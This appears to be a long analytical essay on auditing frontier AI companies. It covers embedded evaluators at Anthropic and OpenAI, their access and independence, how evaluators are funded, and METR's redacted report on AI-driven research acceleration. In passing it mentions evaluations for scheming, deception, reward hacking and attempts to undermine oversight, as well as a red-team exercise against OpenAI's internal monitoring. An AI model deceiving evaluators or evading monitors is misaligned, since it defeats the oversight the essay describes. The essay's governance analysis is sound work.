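The closest model for auditing a whole AI company is the financial audit, in which outsiders examine a company's confidential records and tell investors whether its accounts are fair. Financial auditors follow settled standards, need licences, and can be sued or punished for bad work. AI auditing has only begun to develop standards, and it has no equivalent licensing, liability or penalties.

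Accounting rules specify in detail how a company must report a sale or a debt, and separate standards govern how auditors check the figures. AI has no comparably detailed criteria that everyone accepts. The AI Evaluator Forum, which eight testing and research organisations founded in December 2025, has published an initial standard covering matters such as independence and access. The standard helps people run fair evaluations but does not define how much risk is acceptable. AVERI is working on audit standards, according to Fortune.

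A company's finances are also easier to check than the safety of its models, because an auditor can confirm a bank balance with the bank, but no outside institution can confirm that a model is harmless. Computing power is the closest equivalent to a bank balance. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from companies such as Amazon, which could tell an auditor how much they had supplied.

No official body licenses auditors of frontier AI. The companies that signed the White House Accord promised to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", but NPR points out that evaluators have no uniform rules. A signatory could choose a firm with little relevant experience and still claim to have kept its promise. The FRONTIER Act would partly solve this problem by licensing verifiers, but only those that the largest developers would have to hire.

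Liability is the least settled of the three. In the United States, investors can sue a financial auditor over misleading accounts, and a national oversight board can fine the firm or bar it from auditing public companies. Nobody has established what a careless AI auditor would owe to the people its mistakes harmed. Brundage and colleagues also worry that a developer could sue a small auditor over an honest but damaging report, and they propose limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. Without it, fear of lawsuits could lead auditors to avoid the riskiest systems.

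Finance also shows that having all three is not enough. Scholl notes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined just $745,000. Before the 2008 financial crisis, government-certified credit rating agencies gave their highest rating to bundles of risky loans, partly because the banks selling the bundles paid for the ratings and could switch to another agency.

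### Whether to start before standards exist

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that a mature understanding of AI's risks could easily take decades, so companies should start with imperfect safety practices and keep revising them. He suggests that critics pay less attention to the lack of rigour in early versions, and more to how often companies improve them and whether they resolve the questions they left open. He was writing about companies' own practices, but the argument also applies to audits, because auditors are unlikely to write good standards before they have tried auditing a company.

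Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, want AI to have trusted inspectors before its first disaster, and they use steam boilers as their example. After a boiler explosion killed one person at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an inspection association that grew into today's TÜV safety organisations. The comparison helps their case less than it seems to, because a qualified technician could have spotted the fault in the boiler, while nobody can yet inspect an AI model with that much confidence.

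Scholl's worry about false reassurance is strongest when an auditor declares a company safe. Without an agreed standard, that verdict would mostly be the auditor's own opinion, and it might lead officials to relax. An auditor doesn't need such a standard to check whether a company ran the tests it described, included all its internal models and followed its own release procedure. These checks are worth starting now, provided that each report states its assurance level and what the auditor could not see. They would have been useful at OpenAI between the outage its agents caused in July 2026 and the attack on Hugging Face.

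## How independent are the outside evaluators?

An auditor is useful only if it can report bad news without serious harm to itself. METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio are separate from the companies they examine, but that alone doesn't make them independent. Their independence also depends on who pays them, who chooses them, who sets the scope of their work, which employees they can speak to, who can block publication, and who can end the arrangement.

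An evaluator may be independent of an AI company in one respect but not in another. A nonprofit that takes no money from the company may still see only what the company decides to show it, while a firm that depends on the company's fees may get every document it asks for.

### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic set out its programme on 15 October. According to Reuters, it has three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. Evaluators in the top tier have similar publication rights and access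 similar to an employee's.

METR's six staff are in the top tier and SecureBio is in the lowest. Accenture's position is less clear. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture in September, it promised evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, access "comparable to an employee's", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. A month later, Anthropic said all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

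OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine their own training or oversight. Transluce, another research lab that evaluates models, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting flaws in how a task is marked. METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good outputs. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will analyse models during training.

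| Question | METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's other partners | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | METR takes no payment | Accenture and Anthropic expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years; SecureBio's terms not established | METR takes no payment; the others' terms not established |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI, which in many cases also approves each team member |
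| Who sets the scope? | Broad access to risk-related work; Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture | SecureBio reviews one chapter of a risk report; Accenture's scope was still unsettled in September | OpenAI and each assessor agree it in advance; METR's is narrower than METR proposed |
| Which employees can it speak to? | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Not established | Apollo and Transluce: staff OpenAI has approved; the others' terms not established |
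| Who can block publication? | Anthropic has no veto, but can require narrow redactions | SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval | OpenAI can redact confidential information; under Apollo's terms, not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Who can end it? | No law obliges Anthropic to continue | No law obliges Anthropic to continue | Apollo's term is four months and Transluce's is six weeks; no law obliges OpenAI to renew |

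METR has more freedom at Anthropic than any of the four assessors have at OpenAI. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic advised its staff to treat METR's team like colleagues who work on alignment risks. It also reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR's people may also work for rival companies and Anthropic fears leaks. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after an internal review, if the risk at stake justifies it. METR's embedded team also works in isolation, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see what it finds.

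Goodfire's role is the furthest from an auditor's. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, ITPro reports, although Goodfire will also publish findings. It will help debug training runs and improve the models' alignment. This may well make the models safer, but a group that helps fix a model has an incentive to believe the fix worked, so someone else should check it.

Both companies pick their own evaluators, so they could avoid the harshest critics, though they have not obviously done so yet. Zvi, who is otherwise critical of OpenAI's programme, calls its four choices good ones. METR had also publicly criticised Anthropic before it got a desk there. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic gave METR deeper access five months later, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship.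 This is only one case, though, and a company that dropped its critics would probably not announce it.

Anthropic's Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, cites unnamed people as saying that on 5 October both companies were still privately seeking strict control over evaluators' reports. Anthropic's position had reportedly softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

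The same talks covered two ways to protect trade secrets: having company employees watch the embedded teams at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at a competitor at the same time. But staff are less likely to speak frankly with a company observer in the room, and an evaluator limited to one company would depend on that company for all its embedded work.

Evaluators also limit what they say to keep companies' trust. METR tells its staff to base comments on AI companies only on public information, and to leave sweeping statements about companies' capabilities to its official communications. This is sensible for an organisation that handles several competitors' secrets, but it means that the people outside a company who know most about it can't informally correct a misleading claim.

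### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Many safety researchers said the terms OpenAI published fell well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the Slack messages in which OpenAI staff discuss their work.

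Apollo's terms with OpenAI limit its access to staff and information. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo may suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to hide data just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

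Apollo can report something it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo establishes it from other evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps gossip out of published findings, but it also gives OpenAI considerable control over testimony, which is often the only evidence of what managers knew and when, as in the DseWiki case.

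Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI itself acknowledged, in a footnote, that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had argued in October that investigators would ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying the same question would have. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses.)

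OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request official statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

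That is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it is a weak defence of the promise, since Anthropic faced the same lack of standards and still gave METR much broader access a month earlier. The critics' strongest point is about Slack. An assessor who can search old messages may find a problem that nobody mentioned, whereas one who can only request documents has to know roughly what to ask for. Employees may write less candidly if they know that outsiders are reading, but OpenAI could have tried opening a few safety-related channels.

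### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigators.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The *Wall Street Journal*'s sources, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, said they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that. In a statement on 9 October, its research leaders described "a significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the letter the three had published, and said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express'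 *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). They declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. He points out in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that talking to METR was his job. He believes he was fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies ever sharing its intellectual property and calls the stated grounds a pretext.

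Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers can't rebut an accusation that nobody has spelled out. The company's account is not absurd, since an employee who gives trade secrets to a friendly nonprofit has still leaked them. But the company is asking the public to accept its conclusion without seeing the evidence, a habit that outside evaluation is meant to correct.

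The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on the answer. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three warned in their letter that the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak. An OpenAI employee who wants to raise a concern with an Apollo researcher now has to guess what is safe to say. California's whistleblower law would probably not help, because it doesn't protect disclosures to outside evaluators. Clear written rules on what staff may share would help everyone involved, including OpenAI. A list of approved employees may protect those on it, but it leaves the others more exposed.

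Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to cut its ties with METR, but it has not done so. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses. OpenAI then included METR among its four assessors, with the narrower scope.

### Who pays for the work

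METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access to models and let it use them for free (METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*). In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

METR depends on OpenAI more for access than for free computing. The computing OpenAI contributed to the Hugging Face investigation was worth less than 1% of what METR had raised, and METR could buy it if it had to. But only OpenAI can let METR work inside the company. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, similarly told Reuters that evaluators with privileged access know something is expected in return, whether or not anyone says so. METR's caution in drafting its Hugging Face report supports her point.

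Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced a commercial partnership with Anthropic that included training about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture is too large to need Anthropic's money to survive, but its consultants who sell Claude to clients would not welcome a report from their colleagues that it was unsafe.

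### Andersen and Enron

Accounting has had a similar problem with independence. Enron, a Texas energy company, hid large debts in partnerships that it kept off its books, and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Koivula and Tlaie cite the case as proof that financial dependence undermines oversight.

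Money was only part of it. Andersen's people had offices in Enron's headquarters, and some of its accountants went on to work for the client. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's own experts on accounting rules, objected to how Enron treated certain deals, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. The auditors were embedded, in other words, and had plenty of access. They lacked the freedom to annoy the client. (Accenture began as Andersen's consulting arm, but the two had separated before the scandal.)

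Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, made lead audit partners rotate off a client after five years, and made audit staff wait a year before taking a senior finance job at a client they had just audited. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors now does this instead of managers. OpenAI's terms for its assessors likewise include rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

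An experiment in India comes closer than a single corporate collapse to showing how often paid auditors go easy on their clients and whether a different arrangement would have worked better.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of factories with a high potential to pollute. Under the original system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

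They worked with the regulator and 473 factories over two years. About half the factories, picked at random, carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

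They also had engineers measure emissions at factories under the old system to check the auditors' usual reports. Auditors reported that 7% of those factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors often made them up.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change compared with how widely emissions vary among factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

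This is much stronger evidence than the Enron story because the new rules went to randomly chosen factories. It supports having someone other than the audited company choose and pay the auditor. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much assigning auditors at random would have achieved without the repeat measurements or the better pay.

The result is harder to apply to AI. Soot has a legal limit, and a second engineer can measure it again the following week. An AI evaluator's most important conclusions are judgements, such as whether a company's monitoring would catch a deceptive model, and two honest teams could reasonably disagree about them. Repeat checks would work better for narrower findings, such as a model's score on a hacking test.

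Random assignment would also be harder to use in AI. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and enough auditors to spread among them, whereas AI has a handful of leading developers and not many more qualified evaluators, most of whom specialise. A random draw might send SecureBio's biologists to look for scheming models, which is outside their field. A body outside the companies could instead match evaluators to tasks. This would keep the main benefit of the Gujarat design, which is that companies don't choose their own evaluators.

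The study also has little direct bearing on an unpaid evaluator such as METR. Gujarat's auditors presumably feared losing next year's fee. METR could instead lose its access, and a common pool of money would not remove that fear.

### Four ways to fund evaluators

The simplest arrangement is for companies to pay evaluators directly. The fees grow with the industry, and developers bear the cost of checking their own products. The objection is that a client who dislikes the findings can hire someone else next time, as Enron and Gujarat illustrate.

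Koivula and Tlaie propose that companies instead pay into a shared fund, run by an independent nonprofit that would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest. Assessors would have to switch companies after a set period. This closely resembles the Gujarat design. The proposal's weakness is that it would be voluntary, and the fund's managers would know that a company could stop contributing if it felt badly treated.

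Evaluators funded by donations don't need the companies' money. Koivula and Tlaie called philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient in 2025. METR's $71 million suggests that donations may be sufficient for at least one organisation, but smaller groups may still struggle. The more serious objection is that donors have their own interests. Some donors to AI safety groups believe AI could kill everyone, and others made their fortunes from AI. An evaluator that depends on either group may find it awkward to publish results its donors don't want to hear.

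A levy is a charge that companies must pay by law. American banks fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of their main regulators, this way. Companies can't withhold a levy because a regulator annoys them, but they may still have influence over it if only a few of them pay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the bank Washington Mutual supplied 12% to 15% of the revenue of another regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. Some lenders could also choose their regulator by changing the type of charter they held, and the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to that office in 2007. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office. If five AI companies shared a levy equally, each would supply 20% of the money. The risk of influence would be smaller if there were only one body to pay and the law fixed the rate.

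Paying evaluators with tax money would avoid financial dependence on the industry, and Britain's AISI is already funded this way. But governments have their own interests in AI. They want their own companies to win, quarrel with particular firms, and can cut an evaluator's budget or change its leadership after an election. Public money also doesn't guarantee access to models, as AISI found when the White House reportedly asked companies to withhold new ones from it.

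A levy to pay for evaluations assigned by an independent body seems the best of these options, mainly because it is closest to what worked in Gujarat and companies could not stop paying. It would need legislation and a way to keep that body independent too.

### What resident bank examiners can do

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The obvious difference is that bank examiners have legal power. A bank can't choose its examiners, refuse them its records or send them away, and their agency can order it to change its behaviour. A senior examiner must also wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have examined.

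METR does have one advantage over bank examiners in that it can publish its conclusions. Bank examiners' reports are mostly confidential, so depositors rarely learn what the examiners found.

METR's team is also much smaller than a team of examiners at a large bank. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. In 2012, the OCC, a US bank regulator, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase.

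Even they missed a great deal. That year the bank lost more than $6 billion on trades by its London office in the "London Whale" affair. In 2013 a Senate subcommittee found that the bank had left important information out of its reports to the OCC, and that the OCC had failed to follow up when the traders repeatedly broke the bank's own risk limits. The OCC had more staff and legal powers, but these did not make up for its examiners' trust in what the bank sent them.

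Working in the same building for years can also make an examiner less sceptical. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why it had not done more to prevent the financial crisis. He concluded that its staff deferred too much to the banks they supervised, and one employee told him that this had set in within three weeks of starting the job. Rotating AI evaluators regularly would help prevent such deference, though a new team would need time to learn how a company works, and Apollo's whole pilot lasts only four months.

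Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers could no longer end outside scrutiny by letting a contract expire, which would give licensed verifiers part of a bank examiner's power. But those developers could still choose which verifier to hire.

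## How much of the evidence can be published?

Even an evaluator that a company can't dismiss may have to leave its best evidence out of its public report. METR had to do this in November 2026, after assessing how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic asked for the cuts partly because it believed publishing the evidence would make AI more dangerous.

### The case for secrecy

Secrecy is easiest to defend when the evidence of a danger would also help someone cause it. A tester who proves that a model's safeguards fail has found a way around them, and criminals could use that method if it became public before the developer fixed the fault.

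Competition also limits what can be published, because the best proof that AI is speeding up AI research would identify the cause of the speed-up, which other companies could then copy. A food inspector, by contrast, can publish the bacteria count in a pie without revealing the recipe. Even the news that a method works is useful to competitors, who can stop spending money on the alternatives. If the pace of development is itself the danger, publishing the proof could increase that danger.

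Hostile governments would like to steal the models. A list of who can reach the weights, or which monitoring software guards them, would help their spies choose a target. Spies can also combine facts that look harmless separately, such as the location of a data centre and the names of the people who run it.

A company can publish withheld evidence later, but it can't take evidence back once it is public. That is a good reason for caution when the risk is unclear, though delay has a downside too if the public has to make a decision in the meantime.

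These arguments apply much better to some kinds of information than to others:

| Information | What outsiders would gain | Who else could use it | What a company could reasonably publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | A check on whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions | Criminals, if the results include dangerous questions and answers | Scores, methods and failure rates, but not dangerous transcripts |
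| Abilities of internal models | Early warning of what is coming | Rivals, who would learn how far behind they are | Scores on standard tests, without the methods behind them |
| Computing power | A way to tell whether progress comes from bigger training runs | Rivals estimating costs and plans | Rough totals and growth rates, with details later |
| Training methods | An independent view of why progress is speeding up and whether it will last | Rivals, who could copy the methods | Very little at first |
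| Security measures | Some assurance that thieves can't take the weights | Thieves, including foreign spies | The standard the company meets and an auditor's overall finding |

Evidence about training methods is the hardest to publish, because scientists and competitors would want the same details. Much of the evidence METR wanted to publish seems to have been of this kind.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

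METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The work was separate from that of METR's embedded team at Anthropic and began before that team started. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

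The evaluators interviewed about 15 people and studied internal records, including test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and surveys of how much AI helped each team. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by thezvi, quotes METR's report at length. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that develops its own successors.) The quoted passages show that the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics and that Anthropic refused a small number of METR's requests for data.

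METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so it could question Anthropic's measurements but not repeat them.

For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

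That interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

METR also got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later jump. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models, which would make the wider comparison a poor guide to Anthropic.

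METR's figure for the acceleration is higher than the 1.7 given earlier in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that the public can't use (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). METR calls them Models 2, 3 and 4. Their training finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An outsider who followed only Anthropic's releases would have underestimated the pace.

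METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9 and other causes for 0.2. This split is only rough, because one cause can strengthen another. For instance, a newly hired researcher gets more done with a good AI assistant.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause, but it had less evidence for choosing among the other explanations. One Anthropic researcher said colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and an individual's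 speed is different from a company's.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion covers only "well-specified tasks", which software can mark as right or wrong. METR warned that progress on messier work might be slower, Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

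### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could say that Anthropic had removed information and whether any finding depended significantly on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR included a list of important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but it found some of the missing material hard even to describe without revealing it. The effect on readers varies a good deal from one conclusion to another:

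| METR's conclusion | Estimate | How well outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores are rising faster | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Partly: METR published alternative calculations, but outsiders can't test the unreleased models |
| Anthropic is improving its models faster on well-specified tasks | About twice the earlier rate | Partly: METR also relied on evidence it couldn't publish |
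| AI is the main cause | About 80% | Poorly: some of the evidence for weighing other causes is missing |
| No major obstacle will stop further progress within a year | No single figure | Hardly at all: Anthropic removed the analysis of possible obstacles |

METR was not confident in the last conclusion, which matters most for what happens next. Its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it received more detailed information. An outside expert on chips or training data might have spotted a mistake, but would have needed to see the analysis. METR acknowledged that it had not achieved transparency of evidence and that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

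METR was able to share more in its other reviews. When it assessed the risk of rogue AI agents at four companies earlier in the year, it could state that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. For its review of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a version with five passages that were left out of the public one. The subject may explain the difference, because a company can show that its monitoring catches rogue agents without explaining how it trains its models.

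Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he said the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that revealing them could also show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the dangers METR had warned about. He called this a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right choice, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

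The critics mainly object that Anthropic made that choice. Brinsa writes that METR controlled its methods and conclusions while Anthropic controlled the evidence. METR reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions, but accepts them if the report could not have been released otherwise. He also suspects that METR could have made a stronger case for rapid progress if it had been allowed to publish the missing material.

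McCandlish's argument is convincing for details of training, but less so as a reason to let Anthropic judge every case alone, since the company profits from keeping its methods secret whether or not they are dangerous. In Anthropic's favour, it let METR publish the conclusion that progress could speed up further, as well as criticism of Anthropic's earlier reporting. A company trying mainly to protect its image would probably have resisted both more strongly.

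McCandlish also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its progress and where it stands against its safety framework. It is unclear whether Anthropic has published it. Such a report could give readers some of the missing evidence, but Anthropic would again choose what to include.

### What the August risk report left out

On the same day, METR published a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It compares what Anthropic told the public in August about AI speeding up its research with what the company wrote privately.

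Anthropic's August risk report ran to 186 pages and covered February to July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before. Its best tests of research skill were no longer very useful because they had become too easy for the models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products and systems.

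Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

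The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to two and how easily it could be wrong. The exact number matters because companies set thresholds in their safety frameworks, and a reader who hears "not yet" will assume the threshold is still some distance away.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". These judgements are compatible, since an early warning should come while the risk is still low.

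Neither of McCandlish's reasons explains this omission well. A competitor would learn almost nothing useful from knowing that Anthropic might have doubled its research speed, and a thief would learn nothing. Anthropic may have had another reason for leaving it out, such as not wanting to give an uncertain number too much weight. But the sentence was about uncertainty, so publishing it would have helped readers avoid giving the number too much weight.

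Readers waited 83 days for the correction. At the pace METR estimated, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about five months.

METR anticipated part of this problem in its May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, where it said the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work. It also thought Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, but METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Reviewers who can see the private version should always address that question, since nobody else outside the company can.

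### Cotra's argument for publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argued for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), six weeks before METR's report came out. Cotra writes that people are too eager to talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies, because an auditor needs a precise claim and an accepted way to check it. There is no accepted way yet to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and the companies' claims about this are too vague to prove or disprove.

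Cotra therefore wants evaluators to behave more like scientists, forming hypotheses, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they could read the evidence and decide difficult scientific questions for themselves.

She expects three benefits. AI companies would learn enough about one another's safety methods to try them, which competitors find hard to arrange privately. Outside scientists, who gain much less from moving fast than company employees do, could take part in setting safety standards. And people could see which evaluators were doing good work, so a company couldn't easily get away with hiring a friendly one.

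One figure that Anthropic did publish shows how the second benefit might work. *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each contributing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026) used the figure to estimate that, if the new code was as good as the old, AI coding tools alone had more than doubled each researcher's output.

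Others at METR disagree with Kwa, perhaps because more code may mean longer or worse code, and coding is only part of a researcher's job. The figure and Kwa's assumptions are public, so anyone can change an assumption and work out a different answer, but outsiders can't do that with METR's analysis of what might slow Anthropic down.

The alternative is to let trusted intermediaries see everything and tell the public what they conclude. People accept this in many parts of life. Most bank customers, for example, are content to know that an examiner has read the loan files. An intermediary may also see more than the public ever could, because the company can control what becomes public. Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected. Anthropic would probably have shown it much less if METR had insisted on publishing everything.

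Readers also have some reason to trust METR's team. thezvi says its members had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so what they saw seems to have changed their minds.

But the assessment also shows why Cotra wants more than a verdict. METR's researchers disagreed with one another, and both they and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. Another competent team could have reached a different conclusion from the same records. A bank examiner's verdict is easier to accept because examiners broadly agree on how to value a loan.

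Cotra's argument is strongest for evidence about safety methods. If one company finds a better way to catch a deceptive agent, everyone is safer when its competitors copy it. Her first benefit becomes a danger when the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, since competitors could copy that too. For that kind of evidence, trusted intermediaries are probably the better choice for now, as long as the public doesn't have to depend on just one.

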